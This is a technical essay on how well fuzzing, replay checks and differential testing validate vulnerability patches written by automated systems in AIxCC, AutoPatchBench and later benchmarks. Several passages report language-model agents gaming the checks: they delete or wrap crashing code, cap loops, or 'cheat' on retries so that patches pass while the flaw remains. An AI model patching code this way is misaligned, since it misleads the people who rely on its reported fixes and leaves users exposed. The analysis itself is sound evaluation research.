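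Almost all of the loss in the second row comes from the missing patch points, and the multiplier takes away only 0.11. The multiplier becomes severe only when most of a team's submissions are wrong. It still affected the final ranking, because the security company Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before the multiplier and finished 8.7 points behind it, in third place.

*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the fourth-placed team's report, gives the multiplier as 1 − (1 − *r*)/4. This is probably a typesetting error that turned the exponent into a divisor. Under the printed formula, a team with 50% accuracy would lose 12.5% of its points, and no team could lose more than 25%. Zhang and colleagues, who worked with the organisers' records, report a loss of 6% at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%. Both figures match the fourth power in DARPA's guide.

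Team A could not discover its mistake from the competition's responses. During the round it could learn whether a patch had built and passed the functional tests, but the organisers did not run the rivals' crash inputs until after the deadline. A patch that failed the functional tests did not affect the accuracy count, and the team could revise it and try again. DARPA gives two reasons for this leniency: developers often revise a patch after a test fails, and a system might not have been able to run the tests itself. Passing the functional tests is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because a system could keep changing its patch until it passed, which it couldn't do with the rivals' inputs.

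Even a correct patch could count as inaccurate. One patch could fix several flaws, and a team could submit overlapping patches, so the organisers chose which ones to score. They favoured specific patches first, then the smallest set that fixed the most flaws, then later submissions over earlier ones. Patches outside the chosen set lowered the team's accuracy. If both of team A's patches in the last row had been correct, only the later one would have counted, and the score would still have been 5.43. A team that was unsure whether its patch was too narrow could also submit a broader one, but the extra patch would lower its accuracy.

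DARPA's rules also prohibited repairs that hide a flaw from the sanitizer, for instance by moving the vulnerable code into a separate process. They ruled out unrealistic repairs too, such as fixing a double free (releasing the same memory twice) by deleting every call to `free`. Testing with more crash inputs would not necessarily expose either kind of patch, because the patch may keep all of them from causing a crash.

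### What passed the automatic checks and was still wrong

Zhang and colleagues measured how often ordinary mistakes get past automatic checks. After the competition, they gave the 63 planted flaws to two coding agents, neither of which had competed as a standalone entry. MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from the winning team's system, searches the code for relevant passages and writes a patch. Claude Code is Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Both received the organisers' crash inputs, the sanitizer reports and the stack traces, and had three runs per flaw, with up to three patches in each. To pass the usual automatic checks, the patched program had to build, stop crashing on the given input and pass the functional tests. Two security experts then examined the patches that passed.

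| Agent | Passed the automatic checks | Judged wrong | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |

Language model usage cost about $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval. Reviewing the patches took a person-week for each agent, which almost certainly cost more than generating them.

These error rates are for the replay check combined with functional tests, and they do not measure how many wrong patches would have survived the inputs from all seven teams. They also depend on the language models used, and MultiRetrieval used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. The most accurate finalists did better, but for some of them about one in five patches was still judged wrong, despite their additional checks.

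Whether more fuzzing would have helped depends on the kind of mistake. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues list, patches changed what the program does for ten flaws, treated the wrong cause for six, and were incomplete for another six. These examples are not a full count, but they suggest that fuzzing for crashes would have missed a large share of the errors.

#### Changed behaviour

One of the ten is in libavif, an image library. The patch removed the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of images, because it mishandled the neighbouring pixels needed to convert a pixel from one colour format to another. Another patch, in the Java archive library Commons Compress, was supposed to stop an archive from writing files outside its own folder. It converted relative links into absolute ones, when it should only have checked where they pointed.

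Fuzzing with sanitizers would not expose the wrong colours, because the code can produce them even when every memory access is valid and every calculation is well defined. Comparing the output with the reference patch's output could find the error if some test image had an affected edge.

#### The wrong cause

Several planted flaws made a program loop forever. For some of these, the agents capped the number of iterations without correcting the fault that kept the loop running. A fuzzer detects an endless loop when the program exceeds a time limit, so it finds nothing wrong once the cap makes the loop stop in time. However, the program may now produce incomplete output for a valid file that needs more iterations. Both agents and all seven finalists failed to fix four endless loops in two Java libraries, PDFBox and POI.

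Fuzzing is more likely to expose an incomplete patch when the agent adds a check where the program crashed, far from the original mistake, because the same bad value may still reach another part of the program and crash it. But a crash in a different function can look like a new bug, and a tester who compares only stack traces may not connect it with the patch.

#### An incomplete fix

Further crash inputs are best at exposing this kind of error. In libexif, which reads the metadata cameras store in photographs, a pointer still referred to memory the program had freed. The fault was in a shared memory-management function, but the agents repaired the code that called it. Any other caller with the same problem remains vulnerable, and a fuzzer or a rival's crash input that reaches one can trigger the flaw again.

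An incomplete fix in PDFBox would be harder to expose. The flaw let an XML document make the program load outside resources, and the patch omitted one of the security settings needed to prevent this. To find the gap, a fuzzer has to produce valid XML that uses the feature the patch left open, which random changes to bytes rarely do.

#### A new bug

A patch for shadowsocks-libev contained an extra `break` statement, which made part of the encoding code unreachable. A fuzzer that looks for crashes would miss this new bug, because code that never runs cannot crash. A patch for the systemd flaw removed a call that freed memory, causing a leak. A fuzzer could catch the leak if it reached the leaking code and the tester had turned on leak detection, which is available with ASan.

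Some mistakes came from a lack of domain knowledge. For example, some patches to Wireshark, a network traffic analyser, confused the length stated in a packet with the length the program had verified. If such a patch still lets the stated length control a memory access, a fuzzer has a good chance of finding the error, because it only needs to put a false length in the packet.

### How much of this a fuzzer would actually reach

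A fuzzer may fail to find a bug that it could in principle expose. Zhang and colleagues also fuzzed the *unpatched* programs, using 16 processor cores per harness for up to six hours, and repeated this three times. The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The Java programs often needed inputs with a more complicated structure, and the available seeds were worse. Several of the Java flaws also caused only timeouts or exhausted memory, which fuzzers are poorly suited to detecting.

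If fuzzing cannot find a flaw before the patch, a clean run of the same kind of fuzzing afterwards is little evidence that the patch fixed it. Starting from the original crash input can make the flaw much easier to find, because that input already meets most of the conditions for reaching it.

Other flaws can also prevent a fuzzer from testing a patch. One PDFBox harness could reach six planted flaws, four of them timeouts and two of them cases of exhausted memory. The fuzzer kept triggering one easily reached timeout and could not get to two of the deeper flaws. If a team had patched only one of those two, a fuzzer testing that patch would keep hitting the easy timeout and might never run the patched code on an input that tested the fix. To get a useful result, the tester would first have to fix the easy timeout in the test copy, which none of the seven systems tried to do during the competition.

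## FuzzingBrain and Artiphishell: fuzzing a patch for one to five minutes

The finalists had to decide when a patch was good enough to submit, because the organisers did not run the rivals' crash inputs until after the deadline. Every system rebuilt the program and replayed a crash input if it had one, and all but one also ran the project's own tests. Only FuzzingBrain, from the fourth-placed team, and Artiphishell, from the academic team Shellphish, then fuzzed the patched program.

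Zhang and colleagues read the code of all seven systems and recorded which checks each one ran:

| Team | Crash inputs replayed while writing a patch | Crash inputs replayed before submitting it | Fuzzing of the patched program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 1 | all | none |
| Trail of Bits | up to 15 per sanitizer | up to 15 per sanitizer | none |
| Theori | all | all | none |
| FuzzingBrain | 1 | up to 5 | 25 seconds, only for patches written without a crash input |
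| Shellphish | up to 20 per flaw | up to 20 per flaw | 5 minutes |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | all | all | none |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | none |

"All" means every input that the team's own system had found. Replaying a single input while the model is revising its patch saves time, and replaying the larger set can catch a narrow patch before submission.

### FuzzingBrain: no crash input to replay

FuzzingBrain fuzzed a patch only when it had no crash input to replay. Its strategy for this case, XPatch, started once half the time for a task had passed without a crash input. That was three hours for a code change and six hours for a whole codebase.

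For a code change, XPatch gave the language model the full source of every modified function. For a whole codebase, a model first rated each function that the harnesses could reach, on a scale from 1 to 10, for signs of a flaw. XPatch kept at most five functions, each scoring at least 7, and told the model that the flaw was somewhere in them. It then ran libFuzzer, LLVM's coverage-guided fuzzer, on the patched program and rejected the patch if a new crash appeared.

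In the team's own report, Sheng and colleagues say this step lasts 60 seconds, while Zhang and colleagues say 25. The final probably used 25 seconds, because Zhang and colleagues worked from the submitted code and trusted it over what teams told them. Sheng also co-wrote their study.

Either way, passing the check is very weak evidence that the flaw is gone. Suppose a patch for a code change does nothing. FuzzingBrain has already searched the unpatched program for 180 minutes without a crash, so the minute of fuzzing after the patch is in effect minute 181 of the same search. If each minute is equally effective, the first crash is no more likely to come in minute 181 than in any earlier minute, so it would come then in at most one task in 181. Even if only half of all tasks reached XPatch, the check would catch about one useless patch in ninety. The real figure is probably lower, since the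 earlier search also had language models constructing inputs and could use many more processors.

A minute of fuzzing is better at finding obvious new bugs. If the patch makes the record parser crash on ordinary input, the fuzzer will probably trigger the crash within seconds. XPatch rejected good patches whenever the new crash came from an unrelated bug.

### Artiphishell: five minutes after the replays

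Shellphish used fuzzing as an extra check on patches that had already stopped up to twenty crash inputs. Artiphishell had two patch writers. One was a group of language-model agents that explored the code themselves. The other was simpler and made a single request to a model after conventional program analysis had gathered the context. A model also checked whether each patch was superficial or easy to bypass.

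*PatcherY* documents a patcher that Shellphish built for Artiphishell and shows how such checks worked together in 2024, a year before the final. The patcher ran a series of verification passes, beginning with compilation, and a separate program ranked the patches that passed. The whole run took around ten minutes on one Linux kernel flaw.

In the final, Artiphishell kept all its valid candidates, ranked them by the number of crash inputs each stopped, and waited at least an hour before submitting. A patch for a code change lost three of its six points over six hours, so five minutes of fuzzing reduced its score by about 0.04 points, compared with half a point for the hour's wait.

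Zhang and colleagues do not record which seeds the five-minute campaign started from, or what Artiphishell did when it found a crash. The seeds matter a great deal because a fuzzer that starts from twenty old crash inputs spends its time testing code close to the original flaw, while one that starts with no seeds may spend all five minutes on inputs that the program rejects at the first byte. Readers can check this in the code for Artiphishell's final version, which the official AIxCC archive links to.

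### Team Atlanta: new crash inputs against old patches

Team Atlanta, the winner, never fuzzed a patched program. Its fuzzers went on searching the original one, and its patching system, PatchIsland, tried each new crash input on the patches it already had. *PatchIsland* describes the procedure mainly as a way to avoid repairing the same flaw twice:

1. When a crash input arrives, PatchIsland replays it on the existing patches. If one of them stops the crash, PatchIsland treats the input as a duplicate and does no more work on it.
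2. Otherwise it puts the crash in a queue, and an agent writes a new patch for it.
3. PatchIsland tries the new patch on the other crashes in the queue and removes those it stops.
4. It also tries the new patch on the inputs behind each earlier patch. If the new patch stops those as well, PatchIsland merges the two and can update what it has submitted.

(The printed pseudocode has the test in the third and fourth steps the wrong way round, so that it removes the crashes a patch does *not* stop. The text makes the intention clear.)

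With the narrow patch for the record parser, a fuzzer might find a type 2 record an hour later that still crashes the patched parser, and an agent has to fix it. If the agent checks `len > 16` for all types, the new patch stops both inputs and replaces the old one. But the agent may add the check only to the type 2 branch. That patch doesn't stop the type 1 record, so PatchIsland ends up with two narrow patches instead of one correct one.

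This is variant replay with a growing collection, so it still misses bugs that a patch introduces. But the search can continue for the rest of the task, possibly several hours, and it uses fuzzers that have to run anyway. Existing patches covered 65 of the 122 crash inputs that Team Atlanta had to handle in the final.

Time was short even without a fuzzing step. Team Atlanta allowed 30 minutes to repair each flaw, and for one flaw in Wireshark, the build alone took most of that time. Zhang and colleagues blame the limit for a patch the system never finished, although one of its agents could write that patch in the laboratory.

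PatchIsland submitted 42 patches, and the organisers accepted 31. Nearly all the mistakes concerned flaws that the organisers had not planted:

| Flaws | Patches | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 28 | 1 |
| Not planted | 14 | 10 |

*PatchIsland* attributes the difference to functional tests, which the organisers had designed only for the planted flaws. One of the ten wrong patches shows why more fuzzing would not necessarily have helped. A Java program crashed with an array error while reading JSON. The patch wrapped the call in a handler that caught the error and returned nothing, without fixing the fault in the parsing code. After that, fuzzing triggers no crash with this input or any similar one. PatchIsland also treats each later crash input that triggers the same error as a duplicate that the patch has fixed, so it stops working on it.

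Some of PatchIsland's agents tended to produce bad patches quickly, for example by deleting a function or returning early. These patches often passed the automatic checks when a project had few tests. Because PatchIsland submits the first patch that passes, it would usually have submitted one from a fast, careless agent. The team therefore first ran the agents it trusted.

### How accurate the patches were

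The organisers' results give some idea of how well these approaches worked. The percentages and totals below are from Zhang and colleagues, and the number of correct patches is calculated from them.

| Team | Counted patches | Correct | Accuracy | Wrote patches without a crash input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% | no |
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 83.8% | no |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79.2% | no |
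| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75.0% | no |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% | yes |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 31.7% | yes |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% | yes |

The count here excludes duplicates, so Team Atlanta has 37 patches rather than 42. *PatchIsland* reports 20 correct patches for Trail of Bits and 19 for Theori, the reverse of the figures here.

The two teams that fuzzed their patches are at opposite ends of the table, but the figures aren't enough to conclude that five minutes of fuzzing works and 25 seconds doesn't.

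All eleven of Shellphish's patches were correct, but a team whose patches were right 84% of the time, like Team Atlanta's, would get eleven out of eleven about one time in seven. Shellphish also patched a smaller share of the flaws it found, 11 of 28 compared with Team Atlanta's 31 of 43. Strict checks may have removed doubtful patches and some good ones, although Shellphish also lost work to faults in its system, such as a misconfigured budget for language models. The teams also did not all patch the same flaws. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 100% success rate to strict filtering, including the fuzzing step, and to which challenges Shellphish happened to patch.

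Most of FuzzingBrain's strategies started from a crash input and never fuzzed the resulting patch, so its 23.3% doesn't measure how well its fuzzing worked either. Like Theori's, its errors came largely in bursts on one or two challenges. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because the systems wrote many patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. FuzzingBrain discarded a patch as a duplicate if fewer than ten single-character edits separated it from another, or if the two arrived within three seconds of each other for the same crash. It still allowed up to five patches per flaw, so one misunderstood flaw could produce several failures.

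The last column separates the teams more clearly than fuzzing does. The four teams that always started from a crash input each got at least three-quarters of their patches right, while the other three each got at most a third right. Trail of Bits' own account, *AIxCC finals* (2025), groups the company with Shellphish and Team Atlanta as the teams with a conservative patching strategy. The column is weak evidence, though, because two of the seven teams had fewer than five counted patches and the bursts distort the figures for two more.

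Isolating the effect of fuzzing would require running Artiphishell on the same flaws with and without the five-minute step. Zhang and colleagues ran no such comparison for any technique, which they list as a limitation of their study.

### What a clean run shows

Without that experiment, a simple calculation gives some idea of what one or five minutes can achieve. Suppose each execution of the patched program has the same probability *q* of triggering a surviving crash, independently of the others. Then *n* executions all miss it with probability

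(1 − *q*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*qn*)

At 1,000 executions a second, which is plausible for a small parser, the chance that a campaign misses the crash is:

| Length of campaign | Executions | *q* = 1 in 100,000 | *q* = 1 in 1 million | *q* = 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 25,000 | 78% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1 minute | 60,000 | 55% | 94% | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 300,000 | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 3.6 million | under 0.1% | 3% | 70% |

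Fuzzing for five minutes instead of one makes a large difference only in the first of these columns. One minute is enough if the surviving crash is easier to reach than the one in that column. If it is a hundred times harder to reach, both campaigns almost always miss it. To reduce the chance of a miss to 5%, a tester needs about 3/*q* executions. For a crash that one execution in 10 million triggers, that takes eight hours and twenty minutes on one processor core, or about half an hour on sixteen.

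By the same rule, a tester who sees *n* clean executions can say with 95% confidence that *q* is below 3/*n*. That bound is 1 in 100,000 after five clean minutes and about 1 in 8,300 after 25 clean seconds. Neither is very reassuring, because an attacker with a fuzzer can run 100,000 executions in under two minutes.

These figures also depend on how fast the program runs. A large program under sanitizers may run only 50 times a second. A five-minute campaign then has 15,000 executions and misses a crash with *q* of 1 in 100,000 about 86% of the time.

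A tester can roughly estimate *q* by first fuzzing the *unpatched* program from the same seeds. Suppose one execution in 10,000 crashes it, or about one crash every ten seconds. If a narrow patch blocks nine out of ten of these crashes, *q* is 1 in 100,000, so five minutes of fuzzing will probably show that the patch is incomplete, but one minute may well not.

Trail of Bits' fifteen replays test a patch better than their number suggests, because every stored variant already triggers the old flaw and the tester doesn't have to wait for the fuzzer to find it again. If one variant in ten gets past the narrow patch, fifteen variants chosen at random all miss the gap with probability 0.9^15, or 21%. In the example above, fuzzing the patched program for a little over two and a half minutes gives the same chance of missing it. But variants from a fuzzer are hardly a random sample, because the fuzzer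 often makes one by altering another, and fifteen type 1 records with different names test the patch no more thoroughly than one does.

### Why a fuzzer's executions are not independent

A coverage-guided fuzzer builds on its earlier finds, so *q* changes during the campaign, although the calculation treats it as fixed. Before the fuzzer has found a useful intermediate input, such as the record with a long length byte but too little data, *q* may be close to zero, and soon afterwards it may be one in a few hundred. This affects short campaigns most, because they may end before the fuzzer finds its first such input. They also lose time at the start, when the fuzzer runs through its seeds. At 1,000 executions a second, 10,000 seeds take ten of FuzzingBrain's 25 seconds.

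Early luck can also decide the rest of a campaign. Suppose that in half of all campaigns the fuzzer gets past some obstacle almost immediately and *q* is 1 in 50,000 from then on, while in the other half it never gets past and *q* is zero. The average is still 1 in 100,000, for which the table gives a 5% chance of a miss in five minutes. The true chance is just over 50%, because half the campaigns would never produce a crash. Such variation between campaigns makes a miss more likely than the average *q* suggests. This is a reason to run several separate campaigns with different seeds, if some of them would get past the obstacle.

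Research on *residual risk* asks how likely a fuzzer is to find a bug if it carries on after a clean campaign. The software-testing researcher Marcel Böhme approached this by comparing a fuzzer to an ecologist who records species. An ecologist who has seen many species only once can expect to meet new ones soon, and the Good–Turing estimator turns this into a number. If *f*₁ is the number of branches that exactly one execution has reached, then the probability that the next execution reaches a new one is about

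*f*₁ / *n*

Suppose that after five minutes and 300,000 executions there are six such branches. The estimate is then 6/300,000, or 1 in 50,000. If the tester also counts a first crash as a new species, the chance that the next execution crashes can be no higher than the chance that it finds any new species. The estimate is therefore an approximate upper limit on *q*, based on the fuzzer's results for this particular program. A campaign that is still reaching new branches every few seconds when its time runs out has stopped too early, whether or not it has crashed.

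The estimator was also designed for independent draws, and a coverage-guided fuzzer tends to make it too optimistic. When the fuzzer reaches a new branch, it mutates that input heavily, and many of the mutants reach the same branch again. The branch soon stops counting towards *f*₁, although the fuzzer has only begun to explore the code behind it. Researchers have developed corrections for this bias, but the corrected estimates still describe only what this fuzzer would find with this harness and sanitizer.

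## AutoPatchBench: ten minutes of fuzzing checked against human review

The AIxCC results don't show how many wrong patches get past a fuzzer. Meta measured this more directly, though on a small scale, in a case study published with AutoPatchBench in April 2025. Security experts reviewed 44 patches that had passed ten minutes of fuzzing and accepted five.

### The benchmark

AutoPatchBench contains 136 flaws in C and C++ programs, covering 11 types of crash. Meta took them from ARVO, a dataset of more than 5,000 flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found in over 250 projects. For each flaw, ARVO supplies a crash input, the developer's fix, and a way to rebuild the program before and after that fix. A subset, AutoPatchBench-Lite, has 113 flaws whose cause lies within a single function. The released versions contain slightly more cases. Meta's *AutoPatch* documentation lists 142 for the full benchmark and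 120 for Lite, so new scores may not be exactly comparable with those in the announcement.

A patch goes through three stages:

1. The program has to build, and the original crash input must no longer crash it.
2. The patched program has to survive ten minutes of fuzzing with the harness that first found the flaw.
3. The patched program has to behave like the program with the developer's fix, which serves as the reference patch. Meta calls this stage *white-box differential testing*.

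The patch generator sees only the results of the first stage while it works.

### Comparing two patched programs with a debugger

The third stage extends output comparison to the programs' internal state. The model may have changed a different function from the one the developer changed, so the tester first needs a point in execution where both patches have taken effect. Meta uses the call stacks to find that point.

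Suppose the record parser belongs to a program that loads files. The developer put the length check in `parse`, and the model put it in `read_header`, which runs earlier:

```
harness > load_file > read_record > parse          (developer's patch)
harness > load_file > read_record > read_header    (model's patch)
```

A script records the call stack whenever either program calls a patched function. It finds the deepest function that the two stacks share, here `read_record`, and moves up to its caller, `load_file`. After the patched code returns, the script uses LLVM's debugger, LLDB, to read the arguments, return values and local variables in `load_file`. It does this for a range of inputs from fuzzing, and any difference between the two programs counts against the model's patch.

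Some values differ for reasons unrelated to the patch, so the script runs each input three times and ignores values that vary between runs. It also ignores any field whose name contains "build" or "time", because build identifiers stay the same across runs of one program but differ between two programs. This rule would also exclude a field called `timeout`, even if the patch had set it wrongly.

A wrong patch can also pass in other ways. If the analysis times out on both programs, the script treats their behaviour as the same. For some flaws, the crash input never reached the breakpoints in the developer's version, so there was nothing to compare. The inputs may also fail to trigger the difference, as with the `len >= 16` patch if none of them has a sixteen-letter name.

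The opposite error is also possible. If the developer's patch returns −1 for an overlong name and the model's returns −2, `load_file` holds a different value in each program, although both may reject the record and print the same message. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise the method for this reason in *PatchBench*, and their own benchmark compares program state only after the program has finished processing the input.

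### What happened to 73 patches

Meta tested the stages with a simple patch generator. It gives a language model the stack trace and the source of every function in the trace, then prompts the model to rewrite one of those functions. If the mistake is in another function, the generator cannot produce a correct patch. Meta found that this happened often, because a program can corrupt its own data long before it crashes. Restricting the study to the Lite set did not solve the problem, because the one faulty function may not appear in the stack trace.

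With Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's own models, the generator produced patches that passed the replay check for 73 of the 113 flaws. They then went through the other two stages:

| Stage | Removed | Left | Share of those left that experts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and replay check | – | 73 | 7%, if all 29 removed next were wrong |
| Ten minutes of fuzzing | 29 (40%) | 44 | 11% (5 of 44) |
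| Differential testing | 32 (73%) | 12 | 42% (5 of 12) |

The 44 reviewed patches were probably all the survivors, though Meta describes them only as selected from the 73. Twelve patches out of 113 flaws is 10.6%, which fits the 5–11% range Meta gives for all models after the last stage.

If all 29 patches that fuzzing rejected were wrong, it caught 43% of the wrong patches. But Meta does not report any review of those 29, and some may have been correct patches that failed because of another bug in the program. The documentation also separately counts patches that fail the fuzzing stage with "decode errors", so a patch can apparently fail because of a problem in the testing tools. Even a few such mistakes would matter because so few patches were correct. If three of the 29 were correct, fuzzing rejected three of the eight correct patches in the batch.

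Of the 44 patches that survived fuzzing, 39 were wrong. By the same calculation as for the AIxCC systems, ten minutes of fuzzing at 1,000 executions a second has a 55% chance of missing a crash that occurs once in a million executions. A longer campaign might not have helped much, though. Differential testing rejected 32 of the 39 because they left the program in a different state from the developer's fix, and many such differences never cause a crash. Meta doesn't say how many of the 39 still contained the original flaw.

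Differential testing was the more effective filter. It removed 82% of the wrong patches that reached it and kept all five correct ones, but more than half of the patches that passed every stage were still wrong. Meta reports 84% accuracy for this stage, although rejecting all 44 patches would have scored 89%. Five correct patches are also too few to show that the stage rarely rejects correct ones, since a test that wrongly rejects three in ten would still accept all five about one time in six.

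The experts compared each patch with the developer's fix and gave a verdict on all 44. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit in which verdicts were harder to reach. The audit used PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests to show where a patched program and the reference differ. Of 877 patches for ordinary software bugs, it flagged 260. Reviewers examined 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Often nobody had specified what the program should do with the input, or the reference patch had changed some behaviour incidentally. Some of the 39 rejections in Meta's study may have been debatable for the same reasons.

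The other models did about as well as Llama. Roughly 60% of their patches passed the replay check and 5–11% passed every check, with overlapping error margins. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, 69 patches (61.1%) passed replay and six (5.3%) passed every check. These were early-2025 models, and the generator could edit only one function. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best agents in early 2026 correctly patched about 71% of the 63 planted AIxCC flaws. The low success rate is therefore out of date, but the tests would have the same weaknesses whichever model wrote the patch.

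#### Retries and superficial patches

When a patch failed to build or did not stop the crash, the generator returned the error message to the model and prompted it to try again. Meta calls this series of attempts a *trajectory* and limited each one to five attempts. The generator then started again with an empty conversation, with up to ten retries in all.

Of the 73 patches, 44 passed the replay check on the first attempt. (The fuzzing stage had the same split, but Meta does not connect the two.) The number that passed kept rising until the tenth iteration, and Meta suggests that more retries could improve the results.

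It is doubtful that retries lead to better patches if "better" means correct. Meta observed what it calls cheating, where the model changed or deleted code so that the crash could not occur but left its cause in place. This happened more often when the model retried within the same trajectory. A model that has failed to find the cause can still pass the replay check by removing the code that crashes, so retries may add superficial patches faster than correct ones. Meta does not report the share of correct patches by attempt number, which would show whether this happens. Using the tooling to provide a reward for training models, as Meta suggests, carries the same risk.

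Meta proposes letting the model answer that it cannot fix the flaw, and accepts that this might lower the success rate. Meta also notes that the verification stages caught most of the cheating.

### Crashes that have nothing to do with the patch

Meta included a vulnerability in the benchmark only if fuzzing the developer's own fix caused no new crash. Otherwise, a correct patch could fail because of an unrelated bug. For example, suppose the harness for the record parser also calls a checksum function that reads one byte too far when the input is empty. A fuzzer will find that error within seconds, even if the patch handles long names correctly.

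Such bugs are common in fuzzed programs. Kim and Hong, in *BugOss*, collected 20 bugs from 20 OSS-Fuzz projects and restored each program to the version in which its bug first appeared. Eleven of those versions also contained other known bugs. For seven of the eleven, Kim and Hong compared how often fuzzers found the intended bug with how often they found any failure. Each run used six processor cores for six hours and was repeated ten times.

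| Fuzzer | Runs with any failure | Runs that found the intended bug |
|---|---|---|
| libFuzzer | 73% | 0% |
| AFL++ | 63% | 24% |

In three of the seven programs, libFuzzer hit an unrelated bug in every run, on average in under two minutes. A tester who counted every crash in ten minutes of fuzzing would reject any patch to those three programs, even a correct one.

#### Leaving such programs out

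Meta's rule works for a benchmark because Meta can choose which flaws to include. Someone repairing a real flaw has to test the patch in whatever program contains it, and has no accepted fix to fuzz first. The rule also makes the benchmark cleaner than ordinary software, so fuzzing probably rejects fewer correct patches in AutoPatchBench than it would in practice.

It does not remove the problem completely, because one campaign may miss what the next one finds. Let *p* be the probability that a campaign finds a particular unrelated bug. The bug causes a wrong rejection if the campaign on the developer's fix misses it and the campaign on a correct patch then finds it, which has the probability

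(1 − *p*) × *p*

This peaks at 25% when *p* is one half. If the tester runs five campaigns on the developer's fix and keeps the flaw only if all five are clean, the worst case drops to about 7%.

The rule is also useful because a crash may show that the developer's fix was incomplete. *ARVO*, the paper on the underlying dataset, reports wrong crash or fix data in 1,518 of 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records. But a fix that doesn't address the real cause may still survive a short fuzzing campaign. Shen and colleagues, who also started from ARVO, inspected every reference patch by hand and discarded those that missed the cause.

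#### Running each crash on the unpatched program

Another remedy is to take every input that crashes the patched program and run it on the old one. Google does something similar with CIFuzz, a service that fuzzes proposed changes to a project for ten minutes by default. According to OSS-Fuzz's *Continuous Integration* documentation, CIFuzz reports a crash only if the crash is reproducible and does not occur on older builds.

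This works well for an ordinary change, where the aim is to find new bugs. Like Opad's rule, though, it doesn't count the crashes that matter most for a security patch, which are those the patch failed to stop.

A tester could instead count every input that crashes both versions as a surviving crash, but one bug can hide another. In binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs, one function divides by zero on certain damaged files, and the program crashes before it reaches an overflow in a later function. After a patch fixes the division, the same file may trigger the overflow. The input then crashes both versions for different reasons, even though the patch is correct.

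Raj, Gibbs and colleagues (2024), in *Fuzz to the Future*, estimated how often this happens in binutils 2.21. They collected 345 distinct crashes, looked for the developers' fix for each, and ran the crash input again on the fixed version. For 93 of them, or 27%, the input triggered a different flaw. A correct patch for one of these 93 would fail even the replay check if the tester required a run without any crash. Raj and colleagues chose an old version because it had many crashes, so the rate in well-maintained software is likely to be lower.

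#### Matching crash signatures

A tester can compare crash reports to distinguish the original flaw from an unrelated one. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a bug-finding benchmark, reduces each crash to a *signature* consisting of the error type and up to three function names from the stack trace. If a crash on the patched program has the same signature as the original crash, the tester counts it as a surviving crash.

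Crash signatures can split one bug into many groups. Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2025), in *GPTrace*, tested several ways of grouping crashes on more than 300,000 crash inputs from 50 known bugs. One tool, Crashwalk, groups inputs only if their stack traces have the same hash, which in practice means the traces are identical. It divided a single bug in the XML library libxml2 into 99 groups, the largest with only 11% of the inputs. A tester who used this method to compare each new crash with one original would fail to recognise at least 89% of the inputs that still trigger the bug, and could accept a patch that fixed nothing.

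Crashwalk rarely grouped different bugs together, but this can happen. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes two overflows in a small device's firmware that start in different buffers and overwrite the same variable, so a tool that looks at the crash can mistake them for one bug. In patch testing, this error leads to rejecting a good patch.

Looser matching reduces the splitting. GPTrace, a tool by Herter and colleagues, uses a language model to turn stack traces and ASan reports into lists of numbers, then groups crashes whose numbers are close. It put all the libxml2 inputs in one group. For another program, which had eight bugs, it produced 22 groups, some of which mixed different bugs.

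Kim and Hong had better results with a separate rule for each bug. They collected failures caused by the intended bug and by other bugs, then chose the simplest condition that separated the two groups. Often the type of error was enough. Otherwise they compared the top of the stack trace, and for two bugs they also had to check whether the run had taken a particular branch. They checked the first failure in each fuzzing run that matched the rule for the intended bug, and that bug had caused all of them. The method required a lot of manual work. It also required examples of the other failures, and a tester with a single crash report doesn't have those.

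#### Using the reference patch as well

In a benchmark, the tester can also run each crash input on the program with the reference patch. *SyzHarness* (2026), which generates harnesses for the Linux kernel, combines several of these checks to confirm that an input triggers a particular flaw. The input must crash the unpatched kernel repeatedly without causing the same failure in the patched one, and the crash trace or execution path must match the code that the patch changed.

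For an input that crashes a candidate patch, the two other programs suggest the following causes:

| Unpatched program | Reference patch | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| crashes | no crash | the original flaw is still reachable |
| crashes | crashes | an old, unrelated bug, or an incomplete reference patch |
| no crash | no crash | a bug that the candidate introduced |
| no crash | crashes | an old bug that both patches exposed |

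The first row can still mislead. Suppose the reference patch rejects names over sixteen letters, while the candidate shortens them and continues. If `store` has an unrelated bug, a forty-letter name may trigger it under the candidate. The unpatched program crashes earlier, in the copying loop, and the reference patch never calls `store` for that record. The candidate has fixed the overflow, but the result looks like a surviving crash unless a reviewer checks the stack trace and sees that the crash is in `store`.

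A tester can also estimate afterwards how often a test rejects correct patches. *Decided or Open?* (2026) uses the fact that language models often reproduce the developer's fix exactly. If the developer changed only the function that the model was asked to rewrite, the copy must be as good as the original, so any failure is an error in the test. The method was designed for ordinary test suites but would also work for fuzzing. Meta's generator rewrites one function at a time, so Meta could search the 29 rejected patches for copies of the developer's fix, ignoring comments and spacing, and rerun the fuzzing on any it found.

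## PatchBench: fuzzing from the original crash input to find its variants

Rewarding a fuzzer for reaching new code does not keep it near the flaw that a patch was meant to fix. In *PatchBench* (September 2026), Shen and colleagues aim the fuzzer at that flaw, collect variants of the original crash input and test every patch against them. They tested 11 agents on 213 flaws and also compared each patch with a reference patch on harmless inputs, which makes this the fullest measurement so far of what the replay check misses.

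### Replay scores of 97%

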